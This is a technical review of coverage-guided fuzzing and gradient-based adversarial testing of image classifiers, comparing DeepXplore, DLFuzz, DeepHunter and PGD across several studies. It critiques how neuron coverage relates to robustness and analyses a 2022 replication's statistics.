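A fuzzer also searches for inputs that increase neuron coverage, the number of neurons whose outputs have exceeded a threshold. This count stays constant as a neuron's output rises toward the threshold, then increases by one when the output crosses it, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient-driven tools therefore select particular neurons and increase their outputs, which do have usable gradients.

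DeepXplore combines this with its search for disagreement between networks. Write Fₖ(x)[c] for the probability that network k gives to label c, and fₙ(x) for the output of neuron n. Pei and colleagues maximise

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

The search goes as follows:

1. Take an image to which all the networks give the same label c, and pick one network j at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no image has activated yet.
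3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the image.
4. Adjust the gradient to fit the constraint, such as a uniform change of lighting.
5. Take a step in that direction, and go back to step 2 until the networks disagree.

The first two terms of the objective push network j's prediction away from the label while keeping the others' predictions on it. The third pushes neuron n toward its threshold. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms. In the experiments, the resulting inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly picked inputs, and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs.

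The coverage term can't help activate every neuron. If a neuron applies the ReLU function to a negative sum, its output is zero and stays zero under small changes to the image. Its slope is therefore zero, so gradient ascent gets no direction from the neurons furthest from activation.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, removed the need for several networks and brought the method closer to a fuzzer. DLFuzz compares a network's label for the altered image with its label for the original, as DeepHunter does. Its objective is

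Σᵢ cᵢ − c + λ · Σᵢ nᵢ

where c is the probability of the original label, the cᵢ are those of the four strongest rivals, and the nᵢ are the outputs of ten selected neurons. After each gradient step, DLFuzz keeps the altered image as a new seed if it raises coverage enough and its L2 distance from the original is below 0.02. It can select neurons that images have activated often, neurons that they have activated rarely, neurons with large weights, or neurons close to the threshold. All four strategies performed about equally well.

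Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on three small MNIST classifiers and three large ImageNet ones, using 20 images for each. DLFuzz found between 135% and 585% more misclassified images, and its changes to the images were 90% smaller on average. DLFuzz's counts are higher partly because it can save several misclassified images from one original, while DeepXplore moves on after the first. Neuron coverage, which doesn't depend on this difference, was only 1.1% to 5.6% higher.

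### Searching without a derivative

DeepHunter (Xie et al.) picks both the transformation and its parameter at random, without using gradients. It can therefore use median blur, whole-pixel shifts or any other non-differentiable operation, but it cannot aim a mutation at a particular neuron or label.

A search can be systematic without derivatives. Among the later tools that Li and colleagues review, DeepSmartFuzzer uses Monte Carlo tree search to find series of mutations that raise coverage. This method tries many sequences and returns more often to those that began well. DeepEvolution runs a similar search with swarm algorithms. Both tools need only the measured coverage of each mutant.

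A tool loses more by ignoring gradients when it has more values to choose. To learn by trial how each pixel of a 28-by-28 image affects the loss, a tester must run the network 785 times, once on the original and once for each changed pixel. Computing the gradient gives the same 784 slopes in one forward and one backward pass. A rotation has only one parameter, and 61 runs are enough to try every whole angle from −30 to 30 degrees. The gradient is a large advantage for fine pixel patterns and a much smaller one for rotations, and only an experiment can show whether following it leads to the worst angle.

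## DeepHunter against gradient attacks, and the value of coverage

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) ran DeepHunter, which mutates images at random, and PGD, which follows the gradient, on the same networks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, the study that Yang and colleagues later replicated. They also tested the assumption behind coverage-guided fuzzing that raising a network's coverage makes it harder to fool. This assumption parallels ordinary software testing, where testers who raise code coverage tend to find more bugs, and fixing those bugs improves the program.

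They used eight classifiers of small images: LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and three convolutional networks for SVHN.

### Training sets with rising coverage

The experiment on coverage and robustness went as follows:

1. Generate a large pool of adversarial images for a network.
2. Pick the 250 images that raise coverage the most and add them to the training set.
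3. Repeat this until there are ten enlarged training sets, the last with 2,500 extra images.
4. Retrain the network on each set, attack the result and measure its robustness.

Yan and colleagues measured robustness in eleven ways, including the share of attack images the network misclassified, its confidence in the wrong label and the size of the change the attack needed. Coverage grew as they added images, but none of the measures improved steadily.

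They then computed Kendall's τ between each coverage criterion and each measure of robustness, over all the networks. τ is 1 if two quantities always rank the training sets in the same order and −1 if they always rank them in opposite orders. Every coefficient was between −0.4 and 0.4, and those for the misclassification rate ranged from −0.2 to 0.2.

This was a fairly weak test. On MNIST, 2,500 images add only about 4% to the 60,000 in the training set. Coverage also had little room to rise. In LeNet-1, the original training set already activated every neuron at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and coverage under some other criteria started above 98%. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that two images can reach 100% neuron coverage in LeNet-1. Coverage and robustness could be related over a wider range of coverage, but a developer with a full training set would be working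 in this narrow range.

The coverage criteria aren't always positively correlated. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.1 had a correlation of −0.26 with neuron coverage at 0.9. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage had a correlation of 0.94, as expected, since both count outputs above the training range.

### How often each tool fooled the networks

Yan and colleagues next generated 1,000 images per network with each tool:

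| Network | Misclassified, DeepHunter | Misclassified, PGD | Mean L-infinity, DeepHunter | Mean L-infinity, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SVHN network 1 | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
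| SVHN network 2 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SVHN network 3 | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD did better than DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks, with much smaller pixel changes. Some advantage is unsurprising, since PGD searches directly for misclassifications rather than for new coverage, as DeepHunter does.

The distances are less informative. Yan and colleagues attribute DeepHunter's large values to its affine transformations and accept that L-infinity is not an ideal measure for such transformations. The CIFAR-10 values above 3 also can't be on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two tools' distances on that dataset may be in different units.

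DeepHunter's misclassification rates depend heavily on the set-up. Mzoughi and colleagues measured far lower rates on LeNet-5 with MNIST and VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. Different settings, or different rules for which mutants to count, probably explain most of the gap.

Yan and colleagues also measured coverage while adding PGD images ten at a time. Most criteria rose quickly and then levelled off, although the network still misclassified the new images. The count of top-k patterns kept rising almost linearly, but it rose just as fast when they added the unaltered originals, so it reflected little more than the number of images. They then modified the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage as it altered an image, and it still succeeded almost every time. A network can therefore fail on images that add almost no coverage, and a fuzzer that keeps only mutants that raise coverage may discard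 good starting points for finding such failures.

### What retraining fixed

Yan and colleagues retrained one copy of each network on coverage-guided images mixed with the original data, and another by adversarial training with PGD. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original network, in percentage points. "Clean" means unaltered test images.

| Network | Coverage-guided retraining: clean | DeepHunter images | PGD attack | PGD training: clean | DeepHunter images | PGD attack |
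|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | +0.1 | +2.4 | 0 | −1.1 | +3.4 | +19.2 |
| LeNet-4 | +0.1 | +2.3 | 0 | −1.7 | +1.1 | +9.6 |
| LeNet-5 | −0.3 | +1.1 | 0 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +30.3 |
| VGG-16 | −82.8 | −47.4 | +8.8 | −5.0 | −1.4 | +39.7 |
| ResNet-20 | −16.4 | +1.4 | +0.1 | −5.0 | −1.7 | +36.6 |
| SVHN network 1 | +4.3 | +6.9 | 0 | −3.9 | −4.8 | +46.6 |
| SVHN network 2 | +3.8 | +5.9 | +0.1 | −6.1 | −4.8 | +44.6 |
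| SVHN network 3 | +1.7 | +5.1 | +1.1 | −4.9 | −5.2 | +50.6 |

VGG-16 is a special case because its accuracy after coverage-guided retraining was about 10% on every test, the same as guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues found that DeepHunter's changes to the images were so large that the training had trouble converging.

They conclude that retraining helps against attacks that use "the same image perturbation strategy" and not against others. Yang and colleagues explain this by differentiability, since gradient-based methods make differentiable changes, while coverage-driven methods can also make non-differentiable ones, such as rotation and blur. On this account, retraining on one tool's images doesn't fix the failures the other finds, because PGD's images include no tilted or blurred digits and DeepHunter's lack PGD's finely tuned pixel patterns. The label "differentiable" is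 inexact, as the previous section showed, but the explanation depends only on the two tools changing images in different ways.

Coverage-guided retraining gave no real protection against PGD. Apart from VGG-16, no network scored above 1.1% under that attack. The effect of PGD training on accuracy on DeepHunter's images is less clear. All three LeNets improved slightly, and LeNet-1 gained more than it did from coverage-guided retraining. The SVHN networks lost about five points, but they lost about as much on clean images, so they may just have become less accurate overall.

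Coverage-guided retraining didn't remove many of DeepHunter's failures either. LeNet-1 classified about 88% of the DeepHunter images correctly before retraining and 90% after it. Because this gain is so small, it is hard to tell how much protection PGD training failed to provide. The 88% accuracy before retraining also conflicts with the earlier experiment's 92.5% misclassification rate, so the two must have used different sets of images. The source of the retraining images is also unclear, because the study's design names DeepXplore and SADL, a method based on how unusual an input is, while the results refer to DeepHunter.

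PGD training also gave little protection against PGD itself on MNIST, where the LeNets reached between 9.6% and 30.5% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had reached 89.3% with a different network. Yan and colleagues mention that adversarial training has difficulty converging, which may explain the low accuracy.

### Adding coverage to a gradient attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, made coverage part of the attack itself. They took PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across a layer. With A for the attack's usual objective, the attack looks for the change δ that minimises

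A(x + δ) + λ · Σₗ KL(pₗ, U)

Here pₗ stands for the outputs of layer l, U for a uniform distribution and λ for the weight of the new term. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In a layer of four neurons, the divergence from uniform is about 1.22 if one neuron produces 97% of the total output and the others 1% each, and zero if each produces a quarter. Lowering the divergence therefore makes the less active neurons more active, and some of them cross the threshold for neuron coverage.

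The term did raise neuron coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, the eight networks started with an average coverage of 22.8%, and the average relative increase was 17%.

Four of the networks were for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering a car. Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, varying the attacks, settings, target layers and values of λ. In every suite, each class started with the same number of images. For the steering networks, they divided the angles into 25 intervals and treated each interval as a class.

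They checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects:

- **Defects** is the share of images on which the attack succeeded.
- **Naturalness** comes from two automatic scores, the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, both of which rely on a network trained on photographs. The researchers left MNIST out of this part because the scores don't suit handwritten digits.
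- **Impartiality** is how evenly the network's predictions are spread over the labels. A suite on which the network always answers "8" exercises very little of its behaviour.

For each property they obtained 64 results and set 0.7 as the level for a strong correlation:

| Property | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
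| Impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Impartiality falls because, even before an attack, images of some classes activate more neurons than images of other classes. An attack designed to increase coverage therefore pushes images towards those classes.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased predictions. The correlations with defects are more mixed than this suggests. Nine coefficients are 0.3 or higher and ten are −0.3 or lower. Most of those for the CIFAR-10 classifier ResNet56 are between 0.5 and 0.6, while one for DenseNet121, also a CIFAR-10 classifier, is −0.83. Neuron coverage seems more unreliable than consistently harmful as a guide to defects.

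Raising λ did reduce the attacks' average success rate, from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. But adding any second goal can make an optimiser worse at its first, so this drop doesn't show that high coverage itself prevents failures. DeepHunter also uses coverage differently, only to decide which mutants to keep. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against using coverage as the objective of test generation, and they don't claim that it is useless.

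### Better results from other criteria

Later studies are more favourable to coverage, though mostly to criteria that don't count individual neurons. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020, a group unrelated to the Chen and Yan named earlier) corrected a flaw in the early experiments, which had compared test sets of different sizes. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images, ResNet-20 had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

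They therefore fixed the test set size at 1,000 images. For nine pairs of dataset and network, they built hundreds of these sets with different shares of adversarial images and checked whether coverage rose with that share. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation reached 0.4, a moderate level, in only 1 of 29 combinations of network and attack. Strong activation coverage reached that level in 5 of 29, the most of any neuron-counting criterion.

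Likelihood-based surprise coverage did better. It gives each image a surprise score by estimating how rare the network's activations on it were among the training images, then divides the range of scores into sections and counts the sections that a test set reaches. This criterion had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs. On LeNet-5 the correlation was 0.91 or higher for all four attacks, but on two ImageNet classifiers it was close to zero.

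On a steering network called Dave, test sets with more images whose pixel values had been changed to alter the lighting had lower neuron coverage (a correlation of −0.86) and higher surprise coverage (0.96).

But surprise coverage is sensitive to its settings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the upper limit on the scores to exclude the most surprising tenth, the correlations on LeNet-5 fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. A tester has no obvious way to choose the right limit in advance.

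Yan, Chen and colleagues' 2023 revision, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, is more positive. It finds that neuron-counting and surprise-based criteria complement each other, which gives a tester a reason to measure both. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) finds some neuron coverage criteria useful for judging how comprehensive a test set is, but not robust enough.

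Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, a study whose conference version appeared in 2023, replaced the counting of neurons altogether. Their criterion, NLC, measures how much the neurons in each layer vary, separately and together. For a layer with m neurons, it is

(1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the test set, or the variance if i = j. NLC adds up this value over all layers. It needs no threshold and no number of sections.

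Suppose a layer has two neurons, each of which outputs 0 or 1. If two images give (0, 0) and two give (1, 1), all four entries of the covariance matrix are 0.25 and the layer scores 0.25. If the four images give (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the covariance between the neurons is zero and the score falls to 0.125. NLC is therefore higher when neurons vary together, and it can be lower for a test set that produces more combinations of activity.

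In practice it was still much better than the older criteria at telling variety from quantity. Yuan and colleagues compared the standard CIFAR-10 test set with noisy copies of just 100 of its images. For ResNet50, these are the amounts of coverage that each set added to that of the training data:

| Test set | k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different photographs | 8.52% | 1.03 |
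| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 26.96% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 28.37% | 0.47 |

A fuzzer guided by k-multisection coverage could thus make excellent progress, by its own measure, just by adding noise to the same few images.

### Whether guidance finds more failures than random mutation

DeepHunter's failed tests show that its transformations can make a classifier fail, but not that coverage guidance helped find those failures, because random rotations and brightness changes also find some. Papers on fuzzers often support both claims with the same count of failed tests. According to Yan and colleagues, Zenan Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that the failures credited to high coverage more likely come from a search already aimed at adversarial inputs.

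To test the value of guidance, a researcher has to switch off the coverage check and keep everything else the same. In Xie and colleagues' LeNet-4 experiment, coverage feedback combined with DeepHunter's own rule for picking seeds found about three to five times as many failed tests as random testing did. This result favours guidance, but it comes from a single small digit classifier.

Yuan and colleagues got a very different result on ResNet50. Their fuzzer changed contrast and brightness, shifted, scaled, rotated and blurred images, and also altered their artistic style. It started from 1,000 test images and ran for 10,000 rounds or six hours. Each cell gives the failed tests and the total number of images that the fuzzer kept:

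| Feedback | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Top-k coverage | 844 of 1,458 | 3,127 of 3,967 |
| Top-k patterns | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Strong activation coverage | 5 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
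| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 73 of 93 | 7,246 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

On both datasets, fuzzing guided by each of the five criteria from the LeNet-4 experiment found fewer failures than random mutation. Fuzzing guided by NLC or top-k patterns found more, although the top-k criterion mostly counts images.

Random mutation skipped the validity check as well as the coverage check, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage. It kept every mutant as a possible seed, so rotations and other changes could accumulate until the image was unrecognisable. Some of its failed tests are therefore probably invalid. On ImageNet, its images were less natural than NLC's by the Fréchet Inception Distance (131.85 against 98.87, where lower is better).

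Another difference favours guidance. In each round, a guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutants before finding one to keep, while random mutation kept its first. With the same number of mutants, random mutation might have found many more failures.

The validity check was loose even with guidance. It let a mutation change up to 20% of the pixels by any amount, or all of them by up to 102 levels out of 255, and it compared each mutant with its parent rather than with the original image. The fuzzer also kept misclassified images as seeds, so NLC's 8,716 failures may include many descendants of the same few images. NLC probably helps find failures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

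A fairer experiment would give both fuzzers the same transformations, validity rule and number of network runs. The unguided fuzzer would keep mutants at random, at the same rate as the guided one. The researcher would then count how many different original images led to a valid failed test.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) asked in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* whether coverage helps to pick better images for retraining. They used larger photographs and a harder task, in which the network YOLOv3 draws boxes around people in crowd scenes from the CrowdHuman dataset. They trained it on 10,000 photographs and set aside 5,000 others to mutate. A mutant counted as a bug if the network's average precision, a standard score for finding objects, fell to 60% or less of its value on the original image. Other runs used a stricter limit of 30%.

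In most runs, a bug also had to raise coverage compared with the original photograph. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and the last two together. They then retrained the network on the original data plus the bugs. The table gives the average improvement in precision relative to the original network:

| Source of the bugs | Tested on | Coverage required | Coverage ignored |
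|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mutations | Clean images | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural mutations | Adversarial images | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Adversarial attack | Clean images | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial attack | Adversarial images | 63.50% | 67.19% |

Requiring coverage brought no clear benefit, and ignoring it gave slightly better results in three of the four rows. The differences are too small to show that requiring coverage does harm, since each figure in the last column is an average of only two networks. The requirement can also remove images from the set of bugs but never add any, so the networks trained with it may have had fewer new images to learn from.

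The same table seems to contradict the finding that retraining protects only against the kind of change it uses. Networks retrained on natural mutations, such as changes of brightness and small shifts, improved on adversarial images almost as much as networks retrained on adversarial ones. But the bugs came from photographs the original network had never seen, and precision on clean images also rose by about a quarter, so part of the gain may come from more training data. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also prepared the adversarial images in advance, so a retrained network that handles them might still fail against a new attack that follows the retrained network's gradient.

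## The 2022 replication that divided DeepHunter by transformation type

Yang and colleagues repeated Yan and colleagues' experiments with more attacks and a larger network, and tested why retraining on PGD images had not fixed the failures DeepHunter found. Their abstract credits the earlier study with the explanation based on differentiability. But Yan and colleagues had pointed only to the difference in perturbation strategy, which could mean any difference between PGD and DeepHunter. The replication narrowed this to a testable claim about differentiability.

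### Datasets, generators and retraining

Yang and colleagues kept MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and added EuroSAT, whose satellite images measure 64 by 64 pixels. EuroSAT images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images but far fewer than an ordinary photograph, so all the results below come from classifiers of small images.

They generated test images in five ways:

| Generator | Permitted changes | Search |
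|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | All of its transformations | Random mutation with coverage feedback |
| DH-D | Contrast, brightness, altered pixel values, noise | As in DeepHunter |
| DH-N | Translation, scaling, shear, rotation, blur | As in DeepHunter |
| FGSM | Any change of up to ε per pixel | One gradient step |
| PGD | Any change of up to ε per pixel | Repeated gradient steps |

DH-D and DH-N share a search method and differ in their transformations. FGSM and PGD differ from both in the search as well.

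Yang and colleagues also changed the retraining procedure. Yan and colleagues had used adversarial training, generating new attack images at every step. Yang and colleagues wanted a procedure closer to what developers do, so they retrained an already trained network on the original data plus one fixed batch of its failures. A network retrained this way may still fail on new PGD images made against its updated weights.

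### The results

Yang and colleagues stated six hypotheses about the generators, coverage and retraining. In the table, p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that raise coverage against examples that leave it unchanged | No significant difference on any metric | – |
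| Misclassification by gradient attacks against DeepHunter | Higher for gradient attacks | Below 0.001 |
| Misclassification by DH-D against DH-N | Not significantly higher for DH-D | 0.45 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after retraining | Lower | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on DeepHunter's tests after gradient-based retraining | Lower | 0.024 |
| Protection from gradient-based retraining against DH-D and DH-N | No better against DH-D | Not printed |

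The first comparison includes a control group that the original study lacked. Yan and colleagues added only the images that raised coverage most to their training sets. Without a matching group of images that left coverage unchanged, they couldn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of having more adversarial images. Yang and colleagues compared "coverage-improving" with "coverage-remaining" examples and found no significant difference. Pavlitskaya and colleagues got a similar result for person detection in larger photographs.

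If the two kinds of example are equally useful, DeepHunter discards useful examples when it drops mutants that add no coverage. The finding does not cover every coverage criterion, though, and newer criteria are also in dispute. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews NLC, the criterion that did best in Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment.

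The second comparison confirms the original finding that gradient attacks cause more misclassification than DeepHunter does. The third tests whether the type of transformation could explain this. If gradient attacks succeeded because their changes are differentiable, a fuzzer limited to differentiable changes might also do well. However, DH-D did not do significantly better than DH-N.

### The prediction that failed

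The last comparison is the main test of the differentiability explanation. If the explanation is right, gradient-based retraining should protect better against DH-D than against DH-N. Suppose a developer retrains an SVHN classifier on PGD images, and it still misreads a brightened house number and a tilted one. On this explanation, the training fails on tilted digits because PGD can't tilt anything. It should help more with brightened digits, because PGD and brightening both add values to pixels without moving them.

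Yang and colleagues found no such advantage. They conclude that gradient-based adversarial training cannot repair the defects that a coverage-driven method finds, even when that method uses only differentiable transformations. Whatever the cause, the result is useful to developers because it shows that, in these experiments, retraining on gradient attacks was no substitute for testing with changes in brightness, contrast and noise.

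The finding is weaker as evidence about the cause. The prediction follows from the explanation only if DH-D's changes are similar enough to those used in retraining for what the network learned to apply to them. They might not be, even though both kinds are differentiable. The two groups also don't match the mathematical definition of differentiability, so the experiment can at most rule out an explanation based on these groups.

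A broader version of Yan and colleagues' explanation could also still be right. Uniform brightening and PGD's pixel-by-pixel changes are different perturbation strategies in the ordinary sense of the words, and a network that becomes robust to one may well remain sensitive to the other.

### What a p-value of 0.45 leaves open

A p-value of 0.45 means that the data provide almost no evidence that DH-D causes more misclassification than DH-N, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. Judging how much they might differ requires their failure rates, which Yang and colleagues don't report. They also don't report a p-value for the last comparison, and they word that hypothesis differently in the text and in a table, so the exact basis of their answer is unclear.

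The other p-values (0.45, 0.002 and 0.024) all fit a one-sided Mann–Whitney U test with eleven results in each group, though this is only a rough reconstruction. The test compares every result in one group with every result in the other, 121 pairs in all, and counts how often the result from the first group is higher.

If that was the test, a p of 0.45 means that DH-D had the higher misclassification rate in 63 of the 121 pairs, or 52%. It would have needed 87 wins, or 72%, to reach significance. The 95% margin of error around 52% runs from about 27% to 77%. So DH-D could be clearly worse than DH-N, clearly better or about the same. If its true chance of winning a pair were 70%, a test of this size would miss the difference about half the time. (These figures are calculations from the printed p-values, and the last one also assumes bell-shaped data.)

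A U test also ignores which results belong to the same network. Suppose DH-N has misclassification rates of 40%, 45%, 50% and so on up to 90% on eleven networks, and DH-D scores exactly one point higher on each. If the two were equally good, the chance of DH-D scoring higher on all eleven would be 1 in 2,048, or about 0.0005. But the U test compares every DH-D rate with every DH-N rate, so the large differences between networks hide the small, consistent difference between the generators. DH-D scores higher in only 66 of the 121 comparisons, which gives a p of about 0.37.

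A one-point gap would hardly matter to a developer, but the same thing can happen with larger gaps. A paired test, which compares DH-D with DH-N on each network separately, would be better.

The significant results also need care, because with six hypotheses, the chance that at least one comes out significant by luck is higher than 5%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of hypotheses, which gives 0.0083 here. Gradient attacks' advantage over DeepHunter and the loss of accuracy on ordinary images are still significant at this threshold, but the loss of accuracy on DeepHunter's tests, with a p-value of 0.024, is not.

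### How far each generator could change a pixel

DH-D and the gradient attacks also differed in how much they could change an image. Yan and colleagues had already said that DeepHunter allows larger changes than gradient-based methods do. They used DeepHunter's default limit of 0.2 × 255, or 51 levels, and said they applied it to both DeepHunter and PGD. But the PGD changes they measured were 0.3 (76.5 levels) on MNIST, which exceeds that limit, and 0.031 (about 8 levels) on the other two datasets, which is less than a sixth of it.

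In the replication, Yang and colleagues set the attack limits separately for each dataset and doubled the CIFAR-10 limit to 16. The next table compares their settings with DeepHunter's default. The comparison is calculated from the settings, on the assumption that DH-D kept this default, and is not a result of either study.

| Dataset | DeepHunter's limit | FGSM and PGD | DeepHunter's limit as a multiple |
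|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 76.5 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51 | 16 | 3.2 |
| SVHN | 51 | 8 | 6.4 |
| EuroSAT | 51 | 16 | 3.2 |

DH-D could thus make a house number up to 50 levels brighter, while the images used for retraining differed from their originals by at most 8 levels. A network that had learned to resist every change of up to 8 levels might still fail on such an image. That failure would show that the benefit of retraining doesn't extend to changes six times as large, but not whether the same retraining works against both small brightness changes and small PGD changes.

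The gradient gives an idea of how easily this can happen. Where the loss is roughly linear, with slope gᵢ at pixel i, PGD can raise it by up to

ε · Σᵢ |gᵢ|

and brightening or darkening the whole image by b levels can raise it by up to

b · |Σᵢ gᵢ|

With b = ε, PGD always does at least as much damage, because positive and negative slopes partly cancel in the second sum. But the larger limit can make up for the cancellation. Brightness is the more harmful of the two if

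|Σᵢ gᵢ| / Σᵢ |gᵢ| > ε / b

On SVHN, ε/b is 8/51, or about 0.16, so brightness overtakes PGD when slopes of one sign make up more than 58% of the total. On CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, the share must exceed 66%. On MNIST, ε/b is 1.5, and brightness can't overtake PGD because the left-hand side can't exceed 1. These percentages are only a guide, since a network is seldom close to linear over 51 levels.

MNIST is therefore the fairest of the four datasets for testing the prediction. Most of DH-D's changes there fall within the attack's limit, although DH-D can also change a few pixels by any amount. If the difference in size explains the result, gradient-based retraining should protect better against DH-D than against DH-N on MNIST, even if it doesn't on the other datasets, a pattern that a single p-value for all four would hide.

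The original study contains weak evidence for this. After PGD training, all three MNIST networks became more accurate on DeepHunter's images and all five other networks became less accurate. MNIST was also the only dataset where PGD made changes larger than 51 levels. But MNIST's images, unlike those in the other datasets, are clean grey digits on a black background, which may be easier to learn to recognise under any change.

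The size difference weakens some of the replication's results, but not its finding that gradient attacks caused more misclassification than DeepHunter. The attacks had smaller limits on three of the four datasets, and with equal limits their lead on those three would probably have been larger.

### Unequal strength within DeepHunter

DH-D and DH-N may not be equally strong either. DeepHunter's acceptance condition doesn't limit affine steps, so DH-N's strength depends on the permitted range of angles, shifts and scales. If the range for rotation were 60 degrees instead of 15, DH-N would find more failures, many of them invalid, with the same set of transformations. A comparison of DH-D with DH-N therefore partly reflects the ranges chosen for each.

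The two variants also build different chains of mutations. DH-D can brighten an image, add noise, raise the contrast and add more noise, as long as the total change stays within the limit. If DH-N keeps DeepHunter's rule, it can apply only one affine transformation per lineage, and after that it can only blur.

On MNIST it can barely do that. A blur that averages each block of 3 by 3 pixels changes the pixels along the edge of a white stroke by at least 85 levels, well above 51, so DeepHunter would reject it. DH-N would then be limited to a single rotation, shift, shear or change of scale, perhaps with a very light blur. DH-D and DH-N could have similar failure rates because a long series of small changes happens to be about as harmful as one large movement, which would tell a tester little about either type of change.

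### Lower accuracy and repaired failures

Surprisingly, gradient-based retraining seems to have lowered the network's accuracy on DeepHunter's tests. Retraining also lowered its accuracy on ordinary images, so one possible reason is that the network became less accurate in general. A network that misreads more unaltered digits will probably misread more of their mutants.

To isolate PGD training's effect on mutants, a researcher would have to compare the drop in accuracy on mutants with the drop on ordinary images. In Yan and colleagues' data, the two CIFAR-10 networks lost about 5 points of accuracy on ordinary images after PGD training, but only about 1.5 on DeepHunter's mutants. PGD training may have made those networks more resistant to DeepHunter's changes while lowering their accuracy overall.

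Accuracy is also an indirect measure of repair. Before retraining, a network scores 0% on its own failed tests, so its accuracy on them can't fall. If its accuracy on a fixed set of tests fell, the set must have included mutants that it had classified correctly. For example, if the original network classifies 60 of 100 mutants correctly, and retraining fixes 10 of the 40 failures but causes errors on 15 of the other 60, accuracy falls from 60% to 55% even though a quarter of the original failures were repaired.

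Whether gradient-based retraining repairs defects therefore depends on the share of previously failed tests that the network now gets right and the share of previously passed tests that it now gets wrong. Accuracy combines these two numbers. The first bears on Yang and colleagues' conclusion about repair, while the second could come from the general loss of accuracy.

### Separating type, size and search

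A researcher could test the effect of the size of the changes by repeating the SVHN experiment with DH-D limited to changes of 8 levels and no exemption for a few pixels. Every DH-D mutant would then fall within the attack's limit. If gradient-based retraining then repairs many more of DH-D's failures, the old limit was at least part of the problem. Such small changes will cause few failures, so the experiment needs many starting images.

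Raising PGD's limit to 51 would also match the two, but it is riskier because some house numbers differ from their background by less than 51 levels, and PGD could erase them.

A full experiment would vary the type of transformation, the size of the change and the search method independently:

1. Choose four families of change: free changes to individual pixels, brightness and contrast, Gaussian blur, and rotation and shift.
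2. For each family, find the largest setting at which nearly all human judges still give the original label. Use a quarter, a half and the whole of that setting as the three sizes.
3. Search each family at each size in four ways: at random, at random with coverage feedback, along the gradient, and along the gradient with a coverage term.
4. Give every search the same computing time and the same starting images, and count how many different starting images lead to a valid failed test.
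5. Retrain a separate copy of the network on each set of failed tests, with the same number of images in each. Retrain one more copy on extra ordinary images as a control.
6. Test every copy on new failures from every family, size and search, made from images that played no part in the retraining.

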